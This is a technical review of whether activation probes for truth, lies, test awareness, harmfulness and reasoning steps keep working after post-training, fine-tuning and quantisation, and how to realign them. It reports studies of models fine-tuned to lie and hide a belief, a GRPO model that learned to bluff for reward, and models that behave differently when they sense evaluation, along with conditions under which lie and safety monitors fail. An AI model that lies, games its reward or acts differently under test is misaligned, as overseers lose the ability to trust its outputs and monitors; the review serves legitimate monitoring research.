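Post-training can change how the direction for simple facts relates to sycophantic lies without moving that direction. Suppose that the best probe for sycophantic lies would separate them from honest answers with a $d'$ of 3, an AUC of 0.98, and that each class is spread equally in all directions. A fact probe would then detect these lies with an AUC of 0.74 at 72° to the sycophancy direction and 0.62 at 82°. A ten-degree turn of the sycophancy direction away from a fixed fact direction would therefore be enough to produce the fall in the larger Llama.

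Neither study tested this explanation directly, because Du and colleagues included no sycophantic lies and Ying and colleagues used no frozen probes. One test would be to apply a base model's fact probe to the chat version of the same model, on both simple facts and sycophantic lies. If the explanation is right, the probe should keep its accuracy on the facts and do worse on the lies than it did in the base model.

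The two studies also differ on steering. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, Ying and colleagues found that steering with most directions specific to one kind of truth slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers over wrong ones, while steering with a general truth direction slightly reduced it. Du and colleagues instead measured whether a direction could flip a verdict of TRUE or FALSE. A direction can be good at flipping verdicts without making the model's own answers more accurate.

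*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) gives another reason to interpret Du and colleagues' result narrowly. It shows how much a truth direction can vary with the layer, task and instructions, even when the weights stay the same. The experiments covered four instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models but no base models.

The probe's performance depended heavily on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe fitted to statements like "The city of Boston is in the United States" was almost perfect on such statements from layer 8 onwards. But on negated versions, in layers 4 to 10, it almost always ranked false statements above true ones, with an AUC near 0. This reversal disappeared in the middle layers. Around layer 12, a direction that reverses for negated statements and one that does not each explained about a third of the truth-related variance.

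Du and colleagues also fitted their Llama probes at layer 12. They used negated statements about cities and Spanish words in their copying experiments but left them out of the probe tests. Part of what transferred may therefore have been a direction that works only for statements without "not". Repeating their test on negated statements, or with probes fitted a few layers later, would show how much this matters.

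Probes also detected truth less accurately when the model had to compute it. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of cities. A probe was nearly perfect with two cities in the list. With five, even a probe fitted to statements of that kind had an AUC of only about 0.75, and most of the drop came between two cities and three. A probe fitted to sums with two operations had an AUC of about 0.65 on sums with three.

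Reasoning training might make a difference here, because a reasoning model can write out the count before it gives a verdict. By then, the truth of the statement might be easy to read from the model's activations. Poulis and colleagues probed only the end of the input, before the model had written anything, so their results don't show whether this happens.

The probe's direction also depended on the prompt. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a statement produced a direction with low cosine similarity to the one from the statement alone, while different wordings of the question produced similar directions. For many tasks, probes fitted without the question were less accurate at some layers when the question was present. This is another reason to give a base model and its successor identical prompts.

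Du and colleagues describe their prompts in two different ways. In the main text, each statement follows four worked examples with TRUE or FALSE verdicts. In the appendix, the model receives only the statement when they fit the truthfulness direction. The comparison between models is fair as long as every model received the same prompt, but post-training might preserve a direction under one of these prompts and not the other.

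A truth probe can also fail to generalize beyond the data it was trained on. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) fitted a logistic regression probe to the TruthfulQA dataset, mainly using a chat version of Llama 2. The probe was 82% accurate on TruthfulQA but averaged 54% on eight other datasets. Fitting a probe to more than 40 datasets raised accuracy on new kinds of task to about 70%, with only about ten examples needed from each dataset. The number of datasets mattered more than the number of examples, so fitting on five topics probably gave Du and colleagues a more robust direction than a single topic would have.

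### Lie probes on models trained to lie

An auditor would usually care more about a model's own lies than about whether it recognises a false statement about a city. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, fine-tuned 13 models to hide something. One kind of model assumes the user is a woman and uses feminine forms when translating into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. The models mention the hidden belief in their written reasoning, which is evidence that they are lying rather than just repeating a false answer they learned.

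Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B could already reason at length before the fine-tuning, which was SFT on edited transcripts. The experiment therefore doesn't test the step from a base model to a reasoning model. Cooney and colleagues also refitted every detector for each model, so the poor results below did not come from reusing probes fitted to another model.

Cooney and colleagues tested two probes. The first follows a method from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. It is fitted to activations recorded under instructions to be honest or deceptive, and its score is an average over the tokens of the model's answer, excluding the reasoning. For the second, they asked the model "did you lie in the last message?" and used the activation at its yes or no. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it correctly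 passes, so guessing gives 0.5.

When a prompt told the models to lie, the Apollo probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 and the follow-up probe 0.81. On the models trained to lie, these fell to 0.52 and 0.65, though both probes still had an AUC of 0.75. If the scores followed normal distributions with equal spread, the best threshold for a probe with that AUC would give a balanced accuracy of about 0.68, so the Apollo probe's low accuracy was partly due to a badly placed threshold.

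Cooney and colleagues also prompted the original models to hide the user's gender in the same way, without any fine-tuning. This test helps separate the effect of the training from the effect of the type of lie. The follow-up probe still had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that the fine-tuning caused its later decline. The Apollo probe was already near chance, so it probably never could detect this kind of lie.

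The follow-up probe's decline resembles what Ying and colleagues found for sycophancy. In both cases, a probe fitted to one kind of dishonesty in the later model performed poorly on another kind that post-training had encouraged or created. An auditor refitting an old probe may therefore need to add examples of the kind of dishonesty found in the new model.

A more flexible detector doesn't necessarily solve this. Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied, instead of fitting linear probes. The AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. Transfer was best between superficially similar lies, such as two ways of pretending to lack an ability.

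The best detector in Cooney and colleagues' test was another language model that read the transcript, including the reasoning, instead of using activations. Its balanced accuracy was 0.82. The comparison favours this detector because Cooney and colleagues had discarded responses whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief.

### Truth probes in reasoning-trained models

No one appears to have published a test that applies a base model's truth probe unchanged to a distilled reasoning model or one trained by RLVR. Even the simplest version of this test seems to be missing, although DeepSeek's distilled Llama has the same base model as the models Du and colleagues studied.

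The nearest result comes from *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026), which used GRPO to train a model on logic puzzles. The model receives facts and rules and must judge whether a conclusion follows. It can answer "derivable" and give a proof, or "underivable" and list everything that does follow. A program checks the proof or the list. Bottman and Oblomkov deliberately also rewarded "derivable" answers without a valid proof, so the model could earn reward by bluffing on conclusions that don't follow.

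Before this training, the model's lists passed the check 77% of the time. If a valid list and a bluff each receive a reward of 1, an honest attempt averages 0.77 and a bluff always gets 1, so reinforcement learning favours bluffing. Honesty collapsed in ten of the models trained from this starting point, meaning they correctly answered "underivable" on at most 20% of the underivable puzzles.

Bottman and Oblomkov had fitted a linear probe before the reinforcement learning and applied it unchanged to these ten models. It still separated derivable from underivable puzzles with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.99, but at its original threshold it classified 55% to 98% of the underivable puzzles as derivable. Training had moved the underivable puzzles' scores towards the derivable class without mixing the two classes. In models that ended up honest, the probe was 91% to 99.6% accurate at the same threshold.

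Bottman and Oblomkov conclude that the bluffing models still represent the truth. This is plausible, but the probe might instead track how strongly a model leans towards each answer. Before the training, the true answer and the model's answer mostly coincided, as they did in Jayabahu's ally trials. A model that leans towards "derivable" on every puzzle, but a little less on the underivable ones, would produce the same high AUC and the same shifted scores. This possibility is worth checking because they also found that an update on one puzzle moved the model's verdict on all puzzles almost equally. In either case, the frozen probe recovered a distinction that had almost disappeared from the model's answers.

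The result doesn't show what would happen to a base model's truth probe. Bottman and Oblomkov started from an instruction-tuned, three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and fine-tuned it on the puzzles before the reinforcement learning. Their runs lasted at most 200 steps. They also counted a conclusion as true when it followed from rules in the prompt, which differs from knowing facts such as which country a city is in.

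Bottman and Oblomkov also cite two related findings. Shi and colleagues found that SFT damaged a model's ability to say "I don't know", but that base-model probes, applied unchanged, still separated answerable from unanswerable questions. Taufeeque and colleagues refitted probes after RLVR on code. A probe made for code still separated honest solutions from cheating ones, while general deception probes did much worse.

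Researchers have also probed the reasoning text itself, but for properties other than truth and without transferring a truth probe from a base model. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) describes probes fitted to DeepSeek-R1's own activations that predict its final answer to multiple-choice questions. The probes beat chance well before the reasoning began on one set of general-knowledge questions, but the answer became readable much more gradually on harder science questions. These probes use attention to combine information from many tokens, so they are not standard linear probes.

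*Drop the Act* (2026) describes a probe that detects reasoning written for show and is used to filter a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. The probe reads activations from a frozen copy of the starting model, so it doesn't need to transfer to the model being trained. An auditor could similarly run the successor's text through the old base model and apply a truth probe there. This would avoid the transfer problem, but it could catch only falsehoods detectable from the base model's activations on that text, and would miss any information found only in the successor's activations.

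## Probes for task state, reasoning steps, test awareness and sentiment

Some developers, including those of Olmo 3, publish a checkpoint after every stage of post-training, so researchers can check whether a direction changes at each stage. In the model families they have studied this way, most of the change happens during SFT, which for Olmo 3 Think already includes long reasoning. However, much of the evidence comes from refitted probes, which don't show whether an old probe still works.

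### Test awareness in Olmo 3

A test-aware model distinguishes an evaluation from ordinary use. If it also behaves better during evaluations, the results will make it look safer than it is. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for this distinction in the base, SFT, DPO and Think versions of Olmo 3, at 7 and 32 billion parameters.

They built each probe from 16 pairs of prompts that match in task, style and length. One prompt in each pair implies ordinary use ("You are talking to a real user:") and the other implies a test ("You are talking to an AI evaluator:"). If $a_\ell(x)$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ on the last token of prompt $x$, the direction is

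$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\left(a_\ell(x_i^{\text{user}}) - a_\ell(x_i^{\text{test}})\right),$$

scaled to length 1. A new prompt's score is the component of its activation along this direction, so a low score means that the prompt looks like a test.

Heidari and colleagues computed a new direction for each version of the model, so all of these probes are refitted. The base direction had a cosine of 0.72 (about 44°) with those of the later versions in the 7-billion-parameter model, and 0.83 (34°) in the 32-billion-parameter model. The SFT, DPO and Think directions had cosines of at least 0.998 with one another (less than 4°). DPO and RLVR together therefore barely changed the direction, much as reinforcement learning barely changed the harmful-request direction in the SimpleRL-Zoo models.

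The size of the change at SFT is less certain because the prompt format may have contributed to it. Heidari and colleagues put prompts into each model's official chat template, which only the three later versions had learned to use. They also computed the cosines from unstandardised activations. Repeating the measurement with identical plain prompts and standardised activations would show how much of the 44° came from training.

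Heidari and colleagues tested the probes on 100 real conversations from WildChat and 100 prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark, and repeated the test with ten different samples. The base models already separated the two sets at some layers. The AUC rose at SFT and then roughly levelled off, with a best-layer value above 0.7 in every model. This separation is fairly weak, and some of it may come from the subject matter, because WildChat and MASK differ in topic and style as well as in purpose. At several layers the Olmo probes ranked the two sets backwards, which is hard to explain if the direction tracks only test awareness.

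Heidari and colleagues did not apply the base direction to the later models. If a later model's own probe had an AUC of 0.80, the base direction would have an AUC under the cosine rule of about 0.73 in the smaller model and 0.76 in the larger one. An auditor who kept the old probe would get somewhat worse results, but a probe this weak would not be much use on its own.

### What test awareness predicts about behaviour

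Heidari and colleagues also checked whether the models mentioned being tested. Each version answered 1,000 MASK prompts three times, and GPT-5.4 graded the answers from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (adapting strategically to the test). The table gives the share of answers that received each non-zero grade.

| Version | 7B, weak or ambiguous | 7B, explicit or strategic | 32B, weak or ambiguous | 32B, explicit or strategic |
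|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.17% | 0.33% | 0.37% | 0.53% |
| SFT | 3.57% | 0.17% | 3.30% | 0.07% |
| DPO | 2.27% | 0.23% | 3.70% | 0.13% |
| Think | 3.03% | 0.20% | 5.97% | 0.13% |

Heidari and colleagues conclude that models tend to mention tests more as their internal representation of tests improves. The total number of mentions fits this, rising at SFT along with the AUC, but the whole rise is in mentions graded weak or ambiguous. Explicit or strategic awareness was most common in the base models, although the numbers are tiny (16 answers out of 3,000 in the larger base model and 4 in its Think version). A model that has learned to reason aloud may comment on its prompts more often, which would produce more ambiguous remarks without any change in awareness.

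The probe was also poor at predicting which prompts would draw such remarks. Across all models and layers, the rank correlation between the probe's score and the grade stayed below 0.19 in absolute value, about the same as for random directions. Results were similar at every Olmo stage. However, more than 93% of answers were graded 0, which left very little variation for any probe to predict.

Adding the direction to the activations had a clearer effect. Pushing the Think models towards the test side raised the average grade by up to about 0.7 in the smaller model and 0.2 in the larger. The abstract's claim that the steering effect grows at every training stage is true only of the smaller model. In the larger one, the effect was strongest in the base version, weaker after SFT and DPO, and partly recovered in Think. Each version was steered with its own direction, so these results don't show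 whether the base direction would still work on the later models.

Post-training can also reverse a cue's effect on behaviour. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) compares the Olmo 3 7B base model with its Instruct version in a small pilot, using harmful requests framed as either part of an evaluation or real use. The base model refused 10.7 percentage points less often under the evaluation framing. Post-training raised refusals by 33.6 points under that framing and by 18.6 under the real-use framing, so the Instruct model refused about 4 points more often under the evaluation framing. The pilot used no probes, but it suggests that even if a test-awareness probe transferred perfectly from this base model, auditors could not assume that a high reading predicts the same behaviour in both models.

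### Information held in context

Ravulapalli and Chadha tracked a more basic ability, recall, through the four published stages of OLMo-2-7B: base, SFT, DPO and a final Instruct model trained with RLVR. The final model is an ordinary chat model, not one trained to reason at length. They used the same kind of recall task as in their Olmo 3 coding run.

Probe accuracy rose from 0.787 in the base model to 0.953 after SFT and then levelled off. The model's recall improved in the same pattern, with failures falling from 194 in 400 trials to 58 after SFT, 49 after DPO and 48 in the final model. The correlation between the probe's ranking of the possible answers and the model's own ranking also rose, from 0.367 to 0.667.

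Ravulapalli and Chadha say only that they used the same instrument throughout, not whether the probe was frozen or refitted. Refitting seems more likely, because a frozen probe would have to work much better on the SFT model than on the model it was trained on. If so, the result shows that SFT made the information easier to read, but it is not evidence that the base model's directions survived. The code and data behind these figures are missing from the public release, so other researchers cannot easily check.

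The rise at SFT contrasts with that coding run, where recall and the frozen probe both got worse under RLVR alone. The two runs also differ in model family and training data, so they don't show that SFT is generally better for this ability.

Ravulapalli and Chadha also caution that when a probe beats the model's own answer, the model has not necessarily lost the information on the way to the output. In their counterexample, the right answer is either A or B. The model always gives A a score of 0, and gives B a score of −2 when A is right and −1 when B is right. It therefore always answers A, but anyone who looked at B's score could tell the right answer. Ravulapalli and Chadha also compared scores with activations in Pythia-1.4B, a small model with many released pretraining checkpoints. On the last checkpoint's errors, a classifier that used only the model's scores did about as well as one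 that used its final activations.

### Frozen probes from stage to stage

Two anonymous conference submissions, both public since October 2026, applied frozen probes at each stage. The account below relies on Yusuf Khalid Shire and Sang-Chul Kim's summary of them in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*.

*Fighting the Drift* tests frozen probes after the SFT, preference-training and reinforcement-learning stages of Olmo 3 7B and Qwen3-4B, and compares them with probes refitted at each checkpoint. Most of the gap between frozen and refitted probes appears after SFT. *The Base Case* trains safety probes on the base and post-trained checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B and Apertus-8B, and applies each probe to the other checkpoints without refitting. The probes' rankings hold, but a fixed threshold drifts, though less when the model being updated has already been post-trained.

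These findings can be consistent, because a gap between frozen and refitted probes can open without the frozen probe getting worse. For example, if a probe has an AUC of 0.90 before and after SFT, and a new probe reaches 0.95 on the SFT model, the gap is 0.05. *Fighting the Drift* also measures the share of positive examples a probe detects at a 1% false positive rate, which can fall even when the AUC barely changes.

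Some evidence suggests that refitted probes do improve in this way. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), post-training lowered the error of truth probes on Olmo 3 at every number of training labels. This held for both the 7-billion-parameter model, whose final version was Instruct, and the 32-billion-parameter model, whose final version was Think. Each version apparently had its own probe. Much of the drop in error came earlier, during pretraining. With a million labels, the probe error for the smaller model fell from 0.286 early in pretraining to 0.111 in the released base model.

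SFT can also change which kinds of statements a truth direction works on. For each checkpoint, Laubrock fitted new truth probes to simple statements about cities, then tested them on negated versions. In the base models of OLMo 2 and Apertus 1.5, the probes tended to rank false negated statements above true ones, with a $d'$ of −1.28 and −1.43, or AUCs of about 0.18 and 0.16. After SFT, the probes tended to rank the true ones higher, with AUCs of about 0.69 and 0.98. SFT apparently brought the direction for simple statements closer to one that accounts for negation. Neither model had been trained to reason at length.

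### Where in the prompt a probe still works

Laubrock moved frozen probe weights between base models and their final versions in six families, including Olmo 3 Think, again standardising each model's activations separately. One set of probes classified German texts as written by a person or an AI. These probes lost at most 0.15 in $d'$ on average at any depth when applied to the text itself. They lost an average of 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the layers when applied to the last token of the prompt, just before the model gives its verdict. A loss of 1.0 would reduce an AUC of 0.92 to 0.76.

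Probes for the truth of statements and the honesty of hotel reviews, which Laubrock placed only at the last token, mostly lost 0.5 to 1.1 in the same layers. Post-training seems to have reorganised the model's representations much more at the last token, where the answer forms, than at the tokens where the model reads the text. The averages combine Olmo 3 Think with several ordinary chat models, so they are not specific to reasoning training.

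The good result on the text is weaker than it looks because many of the probes were already at Laubrock's cap on $d'$, which can hide a loss. Only the short chat messages gave an informative test, where the largest loss in any model was 0.16. A classifier that counted words also did at least as well as the probes, so vocabulary alone might explain the transfer.

Probe position may help explain why results for different concepts disagree. Tsatsos averaged activations over the end of a raw prompt, with no question after it, and found good transfer. Heidari and colleagues used the last token before the model replies and found a large rotation at SFT. Testing both concepts at both positions would show whether the position or the concept made the difference.

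### Reasoning steps

*LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (Sun, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether probes for a model's progress through a solution transfer between three versions of Llama-3.1-8B: the base model, Meta's instruction-tuned version and DeepSeek's distilled reasoning model. The models solved grade-school mathematics problems and were instructed to label their steps "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on, and to put a marker before the final answer.

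For each step, Sun and colleagues trained a linear probe on the activation at the token just before the step's label to distinguish that step from all the others. They trained another probe to detect the point just before the final answer. They then applied the frozen probes to the other two models and reported accuracy at the best layer.

The probes for step 1 were 100% accurate when transferred between any pair of models. For step 3, the base model's probes were 91% and 98% accurate on the two later models, and for the final answer they were 94% and 100% accurate. In the other direction, the distilled model's probes were 94% accurate on the base model for step 3 and 96% for the final answer. Across all steps, accuracy exceeded 90% for nearly every pair of models. Most averages over layers also exceeded 90%, so choosing the best layer does not explain the high accuracy.

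Sun and colleagues conclude that the base model already organises its activations by reasoning step and that later training mostly preserves this. The evidence is good for the later steps but weak for step 1. The token before the first label is presumably the end of the prompt, which is the same for every problem, so step 1 would be easy to recognise in almost any model. The later steps also have an obvious cue, because the model can see the labels it has already written and, to write fluently, has to represent that "Step 3" comes after "Step 2".

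To test whether the probes relied on the prompted format, Sun and colleagues removed the formatting instructions and let the instruction-tuned model write freely. They treated its paragraphs, sentences or numbered items as steps and applied the existing probes. Accuracy was 93%, 84%, 83%, 84% and 88% for steps 1 to 5 and 92% for the final answer, compared with an average of 59% for probes trained on shuffled labels. Answers without "Step" labels gave similar results, so the probes don't depend entirely on those labels. They could still depend on how much text the model has written so far, which grows with each step in any format. The check also used only one model, so it doesn't show how well the probes would transfer between models on free-form text.

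At layer 0, a probe on the distilled model recognised the point before the final answer with more than 99% accuracy, compared with 93% for the base model and 80% for the instruction-tuned one. Sun and colleagues interpret this as a sign that reasoning training makes the model move towards its conclusion at an earlier layer. However, activations at layer 0 have had almost no processing and mostly reflect the current token, so the distilled model may just be more consistent about what it writes before an answer, such as a particular line break. The distilled model's probes for steps 3 to 5 were less accurate than those of the other two models, though still above 90%.

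### Whether an answer is correct

Step probes, which track progress through a solution, transfer to new kinds of problems better than correctness probes, even within a single model. Sun and colleagues trained a correctness probe on the instruction-tuned Llama, and it predicted whether the final answer to a grade-school math problem would be right with an AUC of up to 0.87. Its AUC fell to 0.73 on harder mathematics and 0.64 on general-knowledge questions, while the step probes kept accuracies of at least 85% on both kinds of problems.

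Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, studied correctness in five distilled DeepSeek models and QwQ-32B, which Alibaba trained with reinforcement learning. They split each reasoning text wherever the model changed course with a word like "wait" or "alternatively", and used another model to extract and grade each piece's answer. They then trained a small classifier to predict the grade from the last layer's activation at the end of the piece. Their search over classifiers included neural networks but often selected a linear probe.

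On new problems of the same kind, these probes had AUCs above 0.7 in every model, and 0.84 for the distilled Llama on the MATH dataset. Stopping the reasoning once the probe gave an answer a high probability of being correct cut token use by up to 24% without reducing accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues then trained a separate probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that it did much worse. They suggest that training on long reasoning strengthens a model's ability to check itself. The Instruct model is a sibling of the distilled one, and each had its own refitted probe, so this comparison does not test transfer from a base model. The text also differed, with long solutions full of checking from the distilled model and short ones from the Instruct model, so correct solutions may have been easier to recognise in the distilled model's output.

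Sun and colleagues found a fairly strong correctness signal in the same Instruct model, which is another reason for doubt. They used easier problems and combined activations from several points in the solution, which may explain part of the difference. Here too, running the same solutions through the base, Instruct and distilled models would make the comparison fairer.

The frozen correctness probe in the Stanford project did transfer through reinforcement learning, but it started from a model that had already had SFT. A third anonymous submission, *Rankings Survive, Scales Drift*, studies probes that predict errors in models that process images and text. According to Shire and Kim, post-training mostly shifted these probes' scores by a common amount and preserved their ranking. This agrees with *The Base Case* on safety probes, but Shire and Kim do not say in their summary whether any of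 the models had been trained to reason at length.

### Sentiment

Laubrock's hotel reviews bear on sentiment only indirectly. The set contains 1,600 reviews of Chicago hotels, half by real guests and half by paid writers who had never stayed there. The probe separated genuine reviews from fake ones, so its partial loss at the last token, in four model families, is little evidence about a sentiment probe. Both halves include reviews labelled positive and negative, so researchers could use the set, along with a text-only baseline, to test a frozen sentiment probe on a base model and its reasoning-trained successor.

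## Why some frozen probes lose accuracy, and how they are repaired

Probes for harmful requests lost almost no accuracy after distillation, but a frozen probe can lose far more after a short fine-tune. Several studies in 2026 found such losses, in one case after fine-tuning on only 256 examples. None of these studies used reasoning training, and most started from chat models, not base models, but they are still the best evidence on how probes fail and how to repair them.

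### Quantisation and fine-tuning

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) fitted probes to two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and applied them unchanged after twelve kinds of update. Five were forms of quantisation, which stores a model's weights in fewer bits (for example, 4 instead of 16) to reduce the computing resources needed to run it. The other seven used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weight matrices fixed and trains a small correction to them, written as the product of two thin matrices.

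Three LoRA fine-tunes taught general instruction following, refusal, and the removal of private information from text. Three more updates merged the same LoRA corrections permanently into the weights. The last update used QLoRA, which trains the correction on top of a quantised model.

Duan counted each combination of model, concept, update, layer and training sample as one cell. In the 840 quantisation cells, the median AUC fell by 0.002 to 0.006, depending on the type of quantisation, and only 1.9% of cells lost 0.05 or more. After LoRA, 43% of cells lost that much, and after QLoRA, 54% did. About one in seven fine-tuned cells ended with an AUC below 0.70, but no quantised cell did.

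Duan's explanation is that developers design quantisation to preserve what a model computes, while fine-tuning has no such constraint. A LoRA correction can make large changes despite its low rank. At rank 16, the correction to a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has 131,072 trainable numbers, less than 1% of the matrix's entries, but the method does not limit how large those numbers become. The explanation is plausible, but Duan measured only how well the probes worked, not which directions moved.

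The 2,520 cells are also far from independent. All the fine-tuning results come from eight training runs, four per model, and the merged versions failed in almost exactly the same cells as the unmerged ones. However, Duan repeated the refusal fine-tune with three random seeds, and the median loss varied by at most 0.024, so a single unlucky run doesn't explain the result.

### Which concepts are fragile

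The four probes detected private information in a text, harmful prompts, high-stakes situations and what Duan calls refusal-compliance. The refusal-compliance probe separated the safe prompts in XSTest from the unsafe ones, so despite its name it performed nearly the same task as Tsatsos's probe for harmful requests. The table covers all twelve updates. The last column is approximate because it is calculated from the two medians with the formula for $d'$.

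| Concept | Median AUC before | Median change | Cells losing at least 0.05 | Approximate loss of separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57% | 31% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | 36% | 12% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21% | 12% |
| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | −0.005 | 8% | 8% |

The percentages in the fourth column would be higher for fine-tuning alone, because a third of the cells are quantisation cells, which showed hardly any loss. For private information, the share of fine-tuned cells that lost at least 0.05 must be between 82% and 86%.

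Part of the spread between concepts comes from the AUC scale. If every probe lost 20% of its separation, the private-information probe would lose 0.053 of AUC, which would count as a large drop, while the refusal-compliance probe would lose 0.018, which would not. Measured by separation, only private information stands out, and the other three concepts look much more alike.

Duan offers two reasons for that. First, the private-information probe detects a narrow feature, the presence of concrete personal details in otherwise similar text. Such a feature may lie along directions in which activations vary little and which fine-tuning easily displaces. Second, one of the fine-tunes trained the model to handle exactly this kind of text. The second reason can't fully explain the loss, because in a later test the probe lost 0.13 to 0.15 under all three updates, not just the one about privacy.

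### Evidence that the information survives

Refitted probes recovered nearly all of the AUC that Duan's frozen probes had lost, so fine-tuning had evidently changed how the model represents the distinction without removing it.

*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* supports this with harmfulness probes on other models. In eight comparisons between a base model and its instruction-tuned version, the refitted probe's score rose slightly after the update, by a median of 0.006.

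This evidence is weaker for private information, because a text that contains a phone number still contains it after the model is fine-tuned. The updated model still distinguishes texts with private information from texts without it, but it may not have kept a concept of privacy.

### Mapping new activations back to old ones

If an update has moved the activations in a regular way, an auditor can undo the movement without any labels. The auditor runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and records both activations at the probe's layer. For prompt $i$, call the old activation $x_i$ and the new one $y_i$. The next step is to find the matrix $A$ that best turns new activations into old ones:

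$$\min_A \sum_i \lVert A y_i - x_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert A \rVert^2.$$

With the activations as the columns of matrices $X$ and $Y$, the solution is

$$A = XY^\top (YY^\top + \lambda I)^{-1}.$$

The penalty $\lambda$ is necessary because $A$ has almost 17 million entries when activations have 4,096 coordinates, and a few thousand prompts can't determine them all. In practice, the auditor also subtracts each model's mean activation before fitting $A$, so that a common shift doesn't distort the map. After fitting $A$, the auditor applies it to each new activation and gives the result to the old probe.

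The toy probe from the start, with $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = -1$, gave the activation $(1.5, 0.5)$ a score of 1.5. If an update rotates every activation by 90°, this one becomes $(-0.5, 1.5)$, and the old probe scores it at −3.5. The fitted map rotates it back to $(1.5, 0.5)$, which restores the score of 1.5.

Realignment is equivalent to giving the probe new weights, $A^\top w$, because $w \cdot (Ay) = (A^\top w) \cdot y$. This is the correction in Lee and Kondor's proof, with $A$ as an estimate of the inverse of their matrix $M$. It needs no new labels because $A$ is estimated from pairs of activations, and the old probe's weights were already fitted to labeled data.

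The penalty multiplies the fitted map by $s/(s+\lambda)$ along a direction in which the new activations have total squared size $s$. This factor is 0.9 when $s = 9\lambda$ but only 0.5 when $s = \lambda$. The map could therefore be worst at restoring concepts that lie along directions with little variation, as Duan suspects private information does. Including prompts that contain the concept when fitting the map would help, since otherwise there is little data on the concept's directions.

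A stricter version allows only rotations and reflections, which preserve all lengths and angles. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and its solution comes from the singular value decomposition of the same product:

$$XY^\top = U \Sigma V^\top, \qquad A = UV^\top.$$

A Procrustes map cannot shrink the activations, but it also can't undo a change that stretched some directions and squeezed others.

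Duan tested label-free realignment on 216 cells. It repaired all 111 that needed repair; the other 105 had lost too little accuracy to need it. Realignment brought the private-information probes back to an AUC of about 0.86, the same as before the update, and the harmfulness probes to about 0.96. The repair required pairing each new activation with the old one from the same prompt. The probes got much worse when Duan paired activations from different prompts or used a random rotation.

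All the repairs counted as successes partly because the criterion was easy to meet. A repair only had to recover half the lost AUC or bring the AUC back above 0.70, so a probe that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.60 would pass at 0.71. The AUCs for private information and harmfulness are more convincing than the number of successes. Duan also doesn't specify how the map was fitted, which makes the result harder to reproduce.

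Shire and Kim tried both the penalised and the Procrustes map, but their frozen probes had lost too little AUC to need repair, and neither map reliably restored the false-positive rate. They also summarise the most relevant result for reasoning models, which comes from *Fighting the Drift*, the stage-by-stage study of Olmo 3 and Qwen3. In that study, label-free alignment closed much of the gap between frozen and refitted probes, but in some cases it fell short of the refitted probe or did worse than the unaligned frozen probe. An auditor should therefore check a realigned probe on some labelled examples before relying on it.

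### Describing activations by their angles to examples

Another approach is to build the probe on quantities that an update is less likely to disturb. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, choose a fixed set of example prompts, called anchors, and describe each new prompt by the angles between its activation and theirs. With anchor activations $a_1, \dots, a_k$, the description of an activation $x$ is a list of $k$ numbers,

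$$r_j = \arccos\left(\frac{x \cdot a_j}{\lVert x \rVert\,\lVert a_j \rVert}\right),$$

and an ordinary linear probe takes this list as its input. Their "global" version first joins the activations from several layers into one long vector, while the "local" version uses one layer at a time.

If an update rotates all activations together and the auditor recomputes the anchors in the new model, every angle and score stays the same. The description also has the same length for any model, so the auditor can move a probe between unrelated models whose activations have different numbers of dimensions.

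Bakker and Louizos fitted probes to XSTest on instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, then fine-tuned the models on 256 or 512 examples of refusals. The table shows how much the frozen probes' AUC changed. The standard and local figures are averages over six layers, and the global probe used all six at once.

| Model and update | Examples | Standard probe | Global anchored probe | Local anchored probe |
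|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, QLoRA | 256 | −0.093 | −0.042 | −0.074 |
| 3B, QLoRA | 512 | −0.098 | −0.033 | −0.071 |
| 3B, LoRA | 256 | −0.097 | −0.033 | −0.068 |
| 3B, LoRA | 512 | −0.080 | −0.036 | −0.040 |
| 7B, QLoRA | 256 | −0.048 | −0.001 | −0.067 |
| 7B, QLoRA | 512 | −0.058 | −0.012 | −0.075 |
| 7B, LoRA | 256 | −0.081 | −0.003 | −0.130 |
| 7B, LoRA | 512 | −0.051 | −0.004 | −0.065 |

The global probes kept their accuracy much better than standard probes, but probably not because rotation leaves angles unchanged. The anchor activations in these tests came from the old model, so rotating the new model's activations would have changed the angles. When Bakker and Louizos recomputed the anchors in the updated model, the global probes did clearly worse in two of the eight settings and never improved by more than 0.01. The local probes, which also use angles, did worse than standard probes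 on the 7-billion-parameter model.

The successful version also used six layers at once, so a change confined to one layer would affect it less. Testing a standard probe on the same six layers would show how much the angles contribute.

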